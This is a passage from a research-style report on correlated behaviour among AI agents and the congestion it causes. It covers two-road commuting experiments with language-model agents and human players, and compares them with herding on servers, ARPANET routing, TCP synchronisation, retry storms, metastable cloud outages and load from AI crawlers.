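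With GPT-5.4 mini, agents that read the summary numbers aligned every time and finished at 0.996 or higher on average. Agents that read histograms never aligned, and the version with boundaries often left them in two opposed groups. The pattern reversed with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose agents never aligned when they read the summary numbers. With long moves, both histograms produced alignment in all six runs. With shorter moves, one histogram produced it in two of six runs and the other in five.

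The six numbers leave out detail that a histogram contains, so this comparison changes the information as well as the format. To separate the two effects, Ezaki and colleagues showed the models each of 48 fixed situations repeatedly. For GPT, switching between the two histograms of the same data shifted an average of 29 percent of the probability from one action to another. Repeating the same description shifted about 9 percent, and adding irrelevant text to the summary numbers shifted 41 percent. The researchers did not test whether changing the presentation alone could make a whole population align or stop aligning.

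The experiment shows that a developer who tests one model with one description cannot assume that the result will hold for another combination. It does not show that histograms cause or prevent traffic jams, because the agents on the circle had no goal and were not competing.

### The same live input

Most useful agents also read information that changes, such as a price or the load on a server. When Ezaki and colleagues repeatedly gave Claude and Gemini the same description of a situation, each model chose almost the same action every time. If copies of such a model all read the same status page, they could therefore act almost like a single agent.

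Live information also makes choices correlated when a fixed preference would not. Suppose each assistant picks server A with probability 0.9, whatever the status page shows. Two assistants agree 82 percent of the time, but their choices are independent, so ρ is zero, and server A receives about 900 of the 1,000 jobs every minute. If each assistant instead follows the page with probability 0.9, as in the earlier example, two assistants still agree 82 percent of the time, but ρ is 0.64 and the server that receives most of the jobs changes with the page. An operator could handle the constant load on server A by making that server larger, but handling a load that moves would require both servers to be large.

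Ballestero and colleagues asked questions that contained no changing information, so the agreement rates they found show how strongly models favour particular answers and cannot be used as values of ρ.

It is less clear how much a shared signal adds to how alike different models act. Ross and colleagues found that the correlation between models' trades rises with capability, after subtracting the part of each trade that the visible state of the market predicts. This isolates the models' shared quirks, but it also removes much of their common response to the same information. In a crowded environment, that common response could cause most of the trouble.

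### From test answers to actions

Much of the concern about different models rests on the inference that models that make the same mistakes on tests will probably take the same actions too. Some evidence supports this. Fujikawa and colleagues compared 100 models in a simulated household and found similarities in their actions, even across model families, after accounting for success rates and model size. Kuai and colleagues found that pairs of models that shared more errors on one test were also more likely to approve each other's wrong answers on other tests, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5.

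In a test closer to real decisions, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted various jobs. The differences between the models' ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65 across models. This probably overstates how similar the models are, because any quirk in the human's rating shifts all of the differences.

In one simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had picked applicants independently at random. Careful employers would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable, so not all of this gap is due to shared errors.

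The main weakness of the inference is that a crowd can form without any agent making a mistake, as the server example showed. Two models that never erred would have no correlated errors, but they could still choose the same server every time.

Tests also give models no reason to answer differently from one another. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, agreement between different models fell from 36 to 8 percent when they were rewarded for differing. A study that measured only their answers without this reward would have greatly overestimated how often they would make the same choice with it.

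How alike two models look can also depend on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini. In earlier research, human forecasters typically showed correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which measured how far models' responses deviated from what 62 tasks required, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. The weaker models in that study had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other, which goes against the finding that better models are more alike. The format of a question can matter too. Chen found that models all failed together more often on graduate-level science questions when they had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

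Finally, agents in a shared environment change the situation they face next. Ezaki and colleagues tested how Claude responded to a single cluster of agents at different points on the circle. With all three descriptions, its responses included a tendency to move towards the cluster, yet populations given the summary numbers did not align. The researchers suspect that a shift in the angle of Claude's response may be the cause, but they have not shown this. Even measurements of the same model doing the same task did not predict how the group would behave once the agents reacted to each other.

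## How a shared message can keep agents on a crowded road

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) report a separate experiment from the one on the circle in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They gave language-model agents a daily choice between two roads for their commute. Adding one sentence of warning to a traffic tip raised the average trip from 64 to 95 minutes. Nearly all the agents crowded onto one road and kept using it for 100 rounds, although any one of them could have saved more than an hour by switching.

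### The two-road game

Each morning, N commuters choose between two identical roads without seeing each other's choices. If n of them choose a road, the trip along it takes:

travel time = 20 + 80n/N minutes

Driving a road takes about 20 minutes when it is almost empty, 60 when half the commuters use it, and 100 when all of them do.

The average over all commuters depends only on how they divide. If a share p takes one road, each of them travels for 20 + 80p minutes, and the rest travel for 20 + 80(1 − p) minutes. Multiplying each time by the share of commuters who experience it and adding the results gives:

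average travel time = 60 + 160(p − 1/2)²

An even split gives the lowest possible average, 60 minutes. Small departures from it add little time, because the formula squares them. A 60:40 split adds 1.6 minutes, while a 90:10 split adds about 26. If 50 commuters each flipped their own coin, the average would be 60.8 minutes.

Now suppose 47 of the 50 commuters take one road, which takes 95.2 minutes, and 3 take the other, which takes 24.8. If one of the 47 switched, the quieter road would carry 4 commuters and take 26.4 minutes, saving that commuter almost 69 minutes. Since any one of the 47 could gain by switching alone, the split is not a Nash equilibrium. The only stable split is 25:25, because even at 26:24 a commuter on the busier road would save 1.6 minutes by switching.

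This is a congestion trap, in which most agents stay on a crowded option even though any one of them would gain by leaving. A commuter who left would also shorten the trip for the 46 who stayed.

A commuter might stay on the crowded road for fear that the others are about to leave it too. With 47 commuters on that road and 3 on the alternative, this would be a good reason to stay only if at least 22 of the other 46 switched on the same morning.

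### What the four broadcasts did

Ezaki and colleagues used 50 agents that could not communicate, each a separate call to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning mode off. The prompt described the rules and listed the agent's own road and travel time on each of the previous five days. It also asked the agent to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information.

One set of populations received no traffic broadcast, and a second received the previous day's travel times on both roads. A third received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. The fourth received the same tip with a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so the road might become congested. The researchers ran each version ten times, for 60 rounds each time, with different random starting positions.

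| Broadcast | Average travel time | Agents on the busier road | Agents changing road each day | Agents choosing yesterday's quieter road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's times | 71 min | 73% | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 min | 63% | 71% | 54% |
| Tip and warning | 95 min | 96% | 7% | 4% |

Without a broadcast, the agents switched back and forth between the roads together. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road in the second round. All 29 switched the next day, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. From then on, nearly every agent changed roads every day. Delayed reports can cause similar swings in computer networks, because past conditions are a poor guide to current ones if everyone acts on them.

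The tip alone worked well because it divided the agents. On an average day about half of them followed it.

The warning made almost all the agents avoid the quiet road. It added between 27 and 32 minutes to the average trip in each of the ten pairs of runs. Once the crowd was on road A, every new tip named road B but included a warning that B might fill up. The warning kept the agents on A, so the rush to B never came and they received the same message the next morning. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to round 100, and none of the populations escaped this pattern.

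Experience did not help the agents either. In smaller groups of 20, warned agents switched roads after only 3 percent of their slow days. The few that tried the quiet road and had a fast trip almost always went back to the crowded one the next day.

The agents gave a one-sentence reason for each choice. In the one warned run whose reasons the researchers analysed, 89 percent mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choice, but they fit the behaviour. The prompt asked agents to consider others' reactions, which may have encouraged this kind of thinking. That request alone cannot explain the difference between the tip and the warning, because all four versions included it.

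### Steady bias and daily variation

The cost of crowding can come from a response that leans the same way every day or from one that varies. To separate them, let f be the share of agents who choose the road that was quieter the day before. A day's split is equally far from even whether it is measured by f or by p, so the average time lost to crowding is:

extra minutes = 160 × [(average of f − 1/2)² + variance of f]

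Without a broadcast, f was about 0.96 almost every day, and this steady bias accounted for 34.1 of the 34.2 extra minutes. With the warning, f was about 0.04, which is just as far from one half and adds about the same delay. One population moved every day and the other hardly moved, but both lost time because nearly all their agents responded alike. With yesterday's travel times, bias added about 6 minutes and variation about 5. With the tip, bias added 0.4 minutes and variation added 4.

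A low correlation does not rule out this kind of crowding, as with the assistants that usually picked server A whatever the status page showed. In a typical warned run, the number of agents on the crowded road varied from day to day only slightly more than it would have if they had chosen independently, which implies a ρ of about 0.01.

### Changing the message

The crowding depended on the message the agents were currently receiving. In five new runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times in round 31. Between 96 and 100 percent of the agents took the quiet road that morning, so the jam moved there and the average trip took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings between roads then became smaller, and the average trip in rounds 36 to 50 took between 67 and 74 minutes. In the opposite experiment, which replaced travel times with the tip and warning, no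 agent took the quieter road on the first morning of the warning, and the average trip later rose from 72 minutes to between 91 and 96.

These changes show that ending a trap can cause one more day of severe congestion if everyone receives the new message at once. Because they replaced the whole message, they do not test what would happen if an operator deleted only the warning.

Adding the previous day's travel times to the tip and warning helped only a little. The average trip fell from 95 to 86 minutes, and just 13 percent of agents took the quiet road, even though the broadcast included its travel time. Adding the same numbers to the plain tip raised the average trip from 64 to 80 minutes, because more agents followed the tip and the population began to swing between the roads.

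Small changes in the warning's wording also affected the result. One paraphrase produced the same trap, while another gave an average of 83 minutes. A more forceful version, which said that blindly following the tip could backfire, led almost every agent to take the same road and brought the average to 99.8 minutes.

Warning 5 or 10 of the 20 agents in a group worked better than warning all or none. In groups where the unwarned agents received yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with 5, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20.

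A simple calculation explains most of this pattern. About 70 percent of the agents that received travel times chose the quieter road, compared with 4 percent of the warned agents. If a share x receives the warning and each group behaves as it would alone, the overall share choosing the quieter road is 0.70(1 − x) + 0.04x. The agents therefore split evenly between the roads when x is about 0.3, or about 15 agents in a group of 50. In groups of that size, the lowest average travel time came at 12 warned agents. That average was 63.5 minutes, above the predicted 60 or so, because the calculation leaves out daily variation and any effect the groups have on each other. The different messages created a kind of diversity among agents that all ran on the same model.

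### Other models and reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues compared the tip and the warning again with other models and settings. They called a run frozen if, on average, at least 75 percent of agents were on the busier road and no more than 20 percent changed roads each day. The same road also had to stay busier for at least ten rounds in a row. The table gives averages over five runs per message.

| Model | Tip | Tip and warning | Frozen runs |
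|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 min | 94.0 min | All 5 with the warning |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 min | 70.0 min | None |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 min | 74.7 min | None |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 min | 78.4 min | None |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 min | 89.5 min | All 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 min | 88.0 min | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 min | 83.3 min | None |

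Claude and Gemini lost less time to the warning partly because they already did badly without it. Only about a quarter of their agents followed the plain tip, and the warning halved that share. It also made their choices steadier from day to day, which offset much of the added delay. None of Claude's runs counted as frozen, but three of its five warned populations missed the limit on switching by less than one percentage point.

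Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini avoid the full trap, although the warning still lengthened trips in all ten pairs of runs. But reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Luna, a newer model. At its default setting of medium reasoning, Luna froze in every run, even when the agents received only the tip. In the run that the researchers examined, 88 percent of the reasons Luna gave under the plain tip mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. A model that already expects others to follow a tip may ignore it even without a warning. An operator therefore cannot rely on a newer model or more reasoning to prevent the trap.

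### People on the same roads

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play the game online in 12 groups of 20, for 40 rounds. Half of the groups received yesterday's travel times and the other half received the tip and warning. Each participant earned a larger bonus for shorter trips. The average trip took 62.0 minutes with the travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, about as long as if each person had chosen a road by coin flip. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

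People responded in different ways. In the warned groups, 38 of the 119 who answered a questionnaire said they usually took the road that looked faster, and 47 said they usually took the other one because they expected people to switch. Their habits were fairly consistent between the two halves of the game. On average they took the quieter road 51 percent of the time, so those who followed the tip roughly balanced those who avoided it. By contrast, 98 of 100 warned GPT agents followed the tip on fewer than one day in ten.

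This difference between individuals probably helped the human groups stay balanced, but the experiment did not test that directly. The comparison with the agents is also imperfect because the people were not told to consider how others would react.

Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents in 24 groups of 20. Every group received the tip and warning. The participants knew that some players were AI-controlled but not how many. The first and last rows below come from the groups made up of only people or only agents.

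| Agents in the group of 20 | People's average | Agents' average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 min | – | 61.8 min |
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |
| 20 | – | 96 min | 96 min |

The agents kept avoiding the quiet road, and the people learned to use it. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people who took it rose from 62 percent in the first few rounds to 95 percent in the last ten. The people seem to have learned this from their travel times, since they had little idea how many agents they were playing with. On average, they guessed that agents made up 63 to 69 percent of the group, whether the true figure was 25, 50 or 75 percent.

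With 15 agents, the people could do little more. If all 15 agents take one road and all 5 people take the other, the agents travel for 80 minutes and the people for 40, an average of 70 across the whole group. The observed times were very close to these. An agent that switched to the people's road would have reached work in 44 minutes.

*Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) describes a theoretical model with a similar outcome. Some travellers choose rationally between two routes, and others follow the crowd. Traffic stays efficient while followers make up less than half of the population. At half or more, equilibria appear in which all the followers take one route and all the rational travellers take the other.

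The group average hides how much worse the agents did than the people. If the 15 agents had represented real commuters, people who delegated the choice would have travelled for almost twice as long as people who chose for themselves. The size of these effects is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers first filled the groups that needed more people and completed six of the 24 groups after seeing earlier results. Even so, all eight groups with 15 agents were less balanced than any of the other 16.

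### When knowing more roads makes trips slower

In Braess's paradox, opening a new road lengthens every trip even though all drivers choose the fastest route available to them. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) extended this to information in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, where one group of drivers learns about more of the existing roads and has longer trips as a result.

One of their examples has a direct road from home to work and a route through a town, with two roads into the town and two out of it. The first group of drivers knows the direct road but only the slower road into town. The second, smaller group knows the direct road and the faster road into town, and leaves town by a different road. At first, every trip takes 2.5 units of time. When the first group learns about the faster road into town, many of its drivers use it, and the extra traffic pushes the second group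 onto the direct road. The first group also uses the direct road, so its trips become slower. In the new equilibrium, every trip takes 2.75 units.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if every route includes a stretch of road that no other route uses, or if the network consists of several such sections joined end to end. Two separate roads meet this condition, so the GPT agents were not caught in an informational Braess's paradox. Drivers in that paradox cannot gain by switching alone to another road they know about, but agents in the congestion trap know about a better road and don't take it.

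Most real road networks are complex enough for the paradox to occur, so drivers and their software could face both problems. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) found in simulations that the original paradox can still occur when drivers use information like that in navigation apps.

### Information and human drivers

Ezaki and colleagues tested only identical roads. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had groups of 18 people choose between a main road and a smaller side road for 200 rounds. The numbers on each road were close to equilibrium on average, but they fluctuated until the end. Agents might find it easier or harder to split between unequal roads than between identical ones, since one road would be the obvious favourite.

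In a laboratory experiment that Noussair and Qiao report in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving all the human participants information about past congestion made traffic less efficient at first but more efficient in the long run. The warned GPT agents showed no such improvement in 100 rounds. Noussair and Qiao (2025) also simulated groups of six learners in *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency*. In the early rounds, informing half of the learners usually worked better than informing all six. Informed learners move towards the road that would have been better last time, which relieves congestion only if few of them do it.

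Forecasts create a similar problem. In *Route Decision Behaviour in a Commuting Scenario*, Klügl and Bazzan (2004) found that simulated traffic did not reach equilibrium when a large share of drivers reacted to a forecast. The traffic became more stable when drivers tolerated somewhat wrong forecasts.

### Navigation apps

Navigation apps already guide many drivers, and they can concentrate traffic even if each recommendation is reasonable. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. The share of drivers who followed the recommendations ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and the rest took the fastest route with some random error.

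When every driver followed a navigation service, they used 4 to 14 percent fewer road segments, depending on the city and the service. The effect on carbon dioxide emissions in heavy traffic varied more. In Milan, emissions kept falling as more drivers used Google Maps or TomTom, and were 19 to 22 percent lower at full adoption. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 20 percent of drivers used Bing Maps, and at higher levels of use they rose to as much as 9 percent above the level without any app.

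Combining different services gave similar results, possibly because their routes overlapped by about 76 percent on average. The simulation used routes based on typical traffic, so it shows how similar advice concentrates drivers but not how apps and traffic react to each other during the day.

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google tested whether Google Maps could spread drivers out. On alternating days over six months, in ten large US cities, the app steered drivers away from about 100 congested road segments per city and towards alternatives with similar travel times. Fewer than 2 percent of trips received a different route. Speeds rose by about 2 percent on the targeted segments and by 0.35 percent across all the roads that gained or lost traffic.

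Redirecting a small share of drivers was enough to help, just as warning a minority of agents was enough in the two-road game. However, the experiment compared two versions of the same app, so it does not show how much congestion the ordinary recommendations had caused.

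## Delayed reports and retries in computer and power networks

The GPT agents that received no traffic broadcast switched roads together almost every day. Engineers found similar swings in computer networks decades before language models existed. The programs in those networks follow simple rules, so the older work shows more precisely how a delay turns sensible choices into congestion and why some fixes work.

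### Choosing a server from old information

Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* studies jobs that arrive at random times and must each choose one of many servers. A bulletin board shows the length of every server's queue but updates only at intervals, and the jobs cannot communicate. The main simulations used 100 servers, with jobs arriving at 90 percent of the servers' combined capacity.

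Joining the shortest queue works best if the board is always current. If the board is even slightly out of date, this rule can do worse than picking a server at random. Suppose ten of the 100 servers appear idle. In the time a server takes to finish an average job, about 90 new jobs arrive, and all of them go to those ten. Each of the ten receives about nine jobs and finishes one, while the other 90 servers receive nothing new. At the next update the board shows a different set of idle servers, and new jobs all go to those instead. Mitzenmacher calls this "herd behavior" and compares it to what happens when a supermarket announces that aisle 7 is open. The designers of TranSend, a real system, saw the same rapid swings in queue length when their load reports arrived periodically.

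A small change to the rule removes most of the problem. Each job goes to whichever of two randomly chosen servers has the shorter queue on the board. The chance that at least one of the two is among the ten idle-looking servers is about 19 percent, so those ten receive about 17 of the 90 jobs, or 1.7 each, and the other servers keep working. No server can receive more than twice the average number of jobs, however old the board is. In the simulations, this rule performed better than both random choice and the shortest queue over a wide range of delays. Purely random choice did better only when the board was very old.

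The rule works only when there are many servers. With just two, A and B, picking two at random means checking both, so every job joins the same one again.

Mitzenmacher also tested giving jobs reports of different ages. If every job sees the queues as they were exactly T seconds ago, the herd forms as before. If the age of the report varies at random from job to job, with the same average T, even the shortest-queue rule works well, because jobs that arrive together see different reports. Much of the harm therefore comes from jobs sharing the same old report, not from its age alone. Similarly, in the two-road game, warning some of the agents worked better than warning all of them.

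Another remedy is to add each job to the board as soon as it chooses a server, even if finished jobs are removed only at the next update. TranSend's designers solved their problem in essentially this way. When delays were long, this remedy did better than two random choices, but it requires a central board that every job can write to.

Ignoring the reports also prevents herding, but Dahlin (1998) points out that the system may then lose the chance to avoid machines that really are busy. Large services still face this tradeoff. *Balanced allocation* (2026) notes that when servers are spread around the world, the software that assigns requests cannot have perfect information about all of them.

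### The ARPANET's alternating links

Routing in the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, had this problem. From 1979, each node measured the average delay on its outgoing links over ten seconds and reported any significant change to all the other nodes. Every node then recalculated the quickest route to each destination.

*The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) explains why routing by reported delay failed in heavy traffic. If two regions are connected by two equal links, A and B, and most of the traffic is on A, packets queue there and the reported delay on A is long. All the nodes receive this report and move their traffic to B at the same time. The reported delay on B is then long, and the traffic moves back to A. At any moment, half of the capacity is idle.

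In light traffic, a link's delay depends mostly on its length and speed, so the last measurement predicts the next one well. In heavy traffic, the delay depends on how many packets are waiting, and that number changes when routers respond to the report.

In July 1987 the engineers changed the number that each link reported, rather than making the nodes recalculate at different times. Staggering the nodes would have required extensive changes to how they forwarded packets, because packets carried only their destination and nodes with inconsistent information could have sent them round in loops.

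Under the old system, a busy link's routing metric could be 20 times that of an idle link of the same speed, which was enough to drive away nearly all its traffic. The new system capped the ratio at three, so traffic would take a detour of at most two extra links. It also averaged each measurement with earlier ones and limited how much the metric could change between updates. A link that had just come back into service started with its metric at the maximum, so that traffic returned gradually. Khanna and Zinky calculated that, on an average link with traffic at 75 percent of capacity, the old metric would have driven away more than 90 percent of that traffic and the new one less than 30 percent.

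After the change, the average round trip in peak hours fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, even though the network carried 13 percent more traffic. Some of the improvement came from traffic shifting towards closer destinations, but Khanna and Zinky attribute most of it to the steadier routing. In heavy traffic, they aimed to give the average route a good path, because trying to give every route the best path had caused the trouble.

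### Senders that slow down together

Computers on the internet adjust how fast they send data according to whether their packets arrive. Most use a set of rules called TCP, which treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion. In a common version around 1990, a sender that lost a packet cut the amount of data it had in transit to a single packet and then built it up again.

A router, which passes packets from one link to another, holds waiting packets in a queue. If the router drops whatever arrives when the queue is full, it often drops packets from many senders within a short time. A lost packet signals its sender to slow down, so these senders all slow down at about the same moment and the link runs below capacity. They then all speed up until the queue overflows again. Engineers call this global synchronisation.

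Floyd and Jacobson (1993), in *Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance*, proposed that routers start dropping packets before their queues are full. The router tracks the average length of its queue and compares it with two thresholds. It accepts every packet when the average is below the lower threshold and drops every packet when the average is above the upper one. Between the thresholds, it drops each arriving packet with a probability that depends on the average length, so only some senders slow down, and at different times. If 50 equal senders share a full link and two of them cut back to almost nothing, traffic falls by about 4 percent, whereas the link would be nearly idle if all 50 did so.

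This method puts the randomness in the router, so the senders need no new software. A sender's chance of losing a packet is roughly proportional to its share of the link. A gentler response from the senders would help too. Floyd and Jacobson note that synchronisation matters less in DECbit, a rival scheme where each sender slows down only moderately.

### Retries after a failure

When a request fails, most software waits and tries again. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second, and a brief fault makes requests from 1,000 clients fail at once. If every client waits exactly 10 seconds, all 1,000 return together. The server handles 100 and rejects 900, which return together 10 seconds later. Because the server is idle for most of the time between waves, the last clients succeed after 100 seconds, although it could have handled all the requests in 10.

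If each client instead picks its own random delay between 0 and 20 seconds, about 50 requests arrive each second. The number varies but almost never reaches 100, and every client succeeds within about 20 seconds. Programmers call the random variation in delays jitter.

When all clients wait the same fixed time before retrying, their retries are spaced the same way as their failures. This does no harm if the clients failed at different times. If they failed together, they also retry together, and a longer delay won't separate them unless it is also random.

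Random delays also have to be long enough to keep the retries within the server's spare capacity. If the server in the example also receives 60 new requests a second, it has room for only 40 retries a second. Spreading 1,000 retries over 20 seconds would produce 50 a second, so the clients would need to spread them over more than 25 seconds.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Retries can also keep an overload going after the original fault is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named such overloads metastable failures and proposed a common framework for cases that engineers had treated as unrelated.

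Suppose the same server normally receives 80 requests a second, and each client gives up on a request after five seconds and retries up to three times. A short fault leaves 1,000 requests in the queue, which is ten seconds of work. The server handles requests in order, so each client has given up by the time the server answers. The server is running at full capacity, but all of its work is wasted. Each original request now leads to four attempts, so 320 arrive each second and the queue keeps growing even after the original fault is repaired. The queue would shrink only if new requests fell below 25 a second, although the server handled 80 without trouble before the fault.

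Operators often run systems close to this point because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90 percent of requests, the service can take 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

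Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. The outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and in over half the cases engineers had to turn work away before the system could recover. At least 4 of 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were metastable failures. All these failures were serious enough to be reported publicly, so the figures are a poor guide to how often smaller ones happen. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a 2025 paper by employees of a large cloud company, calls such failures rare and says that existing safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in public clouds.

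An AWS outage in October 2025 shows that much of the damage can occur during recovery. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a software fault erased the network address of a database service in Virginia at 11:48 p.m., and engineers had restored the address by 2:25 a.m. In the meantime, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers could not renew its leases, which are time-limited records it needs to start new virtual machines on a server. Once the database returned, the system tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added work to the queue.

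AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 a.m. the system had renewed all the leases. A backlog of network updates then caused further delays, and launches did not return to normal until 10:36 a.m., eight hours after the original fault was repaired.

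The backlog also disturbed the health checks that decide which machines receive traffic. New machines entered service before their network settings arrived, so they alternately failed and passed the checks. The system kept removing working capacity and putting it back until engineers switched off part of the automation at 9:36 a.m. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Khanna and Zinky similarly capped how far one report could shift the ARPANET's traffic.

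The account fits the definition of a metastable failure. The work piled up because one fault had left many leases to renew at the same time, not because many customers had made the same choice.

### Cheap electricity at midnight

A cheap night-time tariff can synchronise electrical devices the way a status page synchronises jobs. A random delay is less effective for devices, however, because they may run for hours.

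The peaks in the table are for a hypothetical neighbourhood of 1,000 homes, each with an electric car that needs two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. Everything else in the homes uses a total of 2 megawatts in the evening and 0.5 megawatts after midnight. The tariff is low from midnight to 6 a.m.

| When the cars charge | Highest total demand |
|---|---|
| On arrival home, with arrivals spread evenly from 5 to 10 p.m. | 4.8 MW |
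| All from midnight | 7.5 MW |
| From midnight, after a random delay of up to 10 minutes | 7.5 MW |
| From start times spread evenly between midnight and 4 a.m. | 4.0 MW |
| In three equal groups, one after another | 2.8 MW |

The tariff moves the peak from the evening to midnight and makes it more than 50 percent higher. Each household saves money, but the local cables carry a higher load than they ever did when people plugged in on arrival. A random delay of up to ten minutes spreads the rise in demand over those ten minutes, which gives power stations more time to respond, but the peak stays the same because all the cars are still charging at 12:10. To lower the peak, start times have to be spread over more than the two hours each car needs to charge.

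Even then, independent random starts spread the load less evenly than a schedule. Cars that start charging at random times between midnight and 4 a.m. overlap most between 2 and 4, while three groups charging in turn use the whole cheap period evenly. However, a schedule needs someone to assign the groups.

### Overloads caused by AI systems

The best-documented overloads from AI so far involve crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to collect training text for language models. They have affected small sites that host software code, such as SourceHut. Its founder writes in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* that he spent between 20 and 100 percent of his working time in any given week dealing with crawlers (DeVault, 2025). In March 2025 SourceHut blocked several cloud providers, including Google Cloud, to keep crawlers out (SourceHut, 2025). In June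 2026 it reported that crawlers had got past its usual defences and made its code service unstable, so it had switched off many of the service's web pages (SourceHut, 2026).

These cases show heavy use, but they neither establish nor rule out that separate crawlers reacted to a common signal or chose the same moment. According to DeVault, the requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, none sending more than one request, and included pages that take a lot of server resources to produce. A single operator hiding behind many addresses could produce that pattern. Whether the crawlers were synchronised affects the remedy, because random delays help when demand exceeds capacity only in bursts. If average demand is too high, the site needs fewer requests or more servers.

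SourceHut (2026) similarly complains that software projects written largely by AI tend to run wasteful automated tests, contain more code and submit changes often, and says that this excessive use can lead to outages. Here too, each project places a large load on the site whether or not the others are active.

*ContinuityBench* (2026) provides clearer evidence of synchronisation. It tested software that passes requests to a second AI provider when the first one fails. When the main provider failed, 100 requests moved at once to Google's Gemini, which limits requests to, for example, 15 a minute. With a retry every two seconds, 100 requests produce 3,000 attempts a minute, 200 times that limit. The retries stayed synchronised, and the limit never reset. Random delays broke the cycle, but at 15 a minute even perfectly spaced requests would take almost seven minutes to get through.

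This happened in a test, not a public outage, and the language model did not cause it. Ordinary code around the model controlled the timing of retries.

Schedules can synchronise agents too. Charapko (2024) describes a database that stopped working because every active client ran the same resource-intensive operation at the same time each day. People who give agents regular tasks are likely to choose round times, such as 9 a.m. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent that many sessions would otherwise contact its servers at the same moment. The agent therefore starts most recurring tasks late, by up to half the interval between runs, to a maximum of 30 minutes. A single task set for the hour or half hour can run up to 90 seconds early. The data company Snowflake also adds a random delay of under two minutes to its coding agent's scheduled tasks, according to Snowflake's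 *Scheduled tasks*. These precautions show that developers expect synchronised demand, but they are not evidence that it has caused an outage.

### Fixed rules and interpreted messages

AI agents most closely resemble older networks when ordinary software controls their timing. A retry loop or a daily timer creates the same rush whether it starts a language model or a backup program, and the same random delay fixes it. Capacity is also calculated the same way. If an agent picks a server by reading an old status page, its request adds the same load however the agent reached its decision.

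The comparison is weaker where the repair depends on a predictable response. Khanna and Zinky could calculate how much traffic would leave a link at each reported cost, because every node applied the same known rule, and could then choose a cap that moved only some of it. An operator who sends messages to language-model agents cannot make that calculation. An ARPANET node that learned of a lower-cost route would have taken it, but most of the warned agents in the two-road game did not, and their response varied with the wording of the warning.

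Different models may also interpret the same instruction differently. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for games about shared resources, telling them to act either selfishly or for the group. The difference between the two kinds of strategy varied by model and was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. However, their method suggests a way to make agents more like protocols. Each model first described its strategy in words and then turned it into a program, which a developer can read and test before anyone uses it. The program can still respond to what happens, without interpreting each new message.

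Limits that the resource itself enforces depend less on how agents interpret information. Floyd and Jacobson's router can keep its average queue under control even if senders ignore the signal to slow down, because it can drop their packets. A server can likewise refuse agents' requests, however they interpret its status page. An agent's response to a refusal is harder to predict than a TCP sender's response to a lost packet. The TCP sender slows down, but the agent might wait, give up or take its request to another service. If many copies choose the same alternative, the overload moves there. An experiment on server recovery with language-model agents has examined part of this problem by testing whether copies can avoid all returning at once.

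## Competing for scarce capacity, and whether stronger models do better

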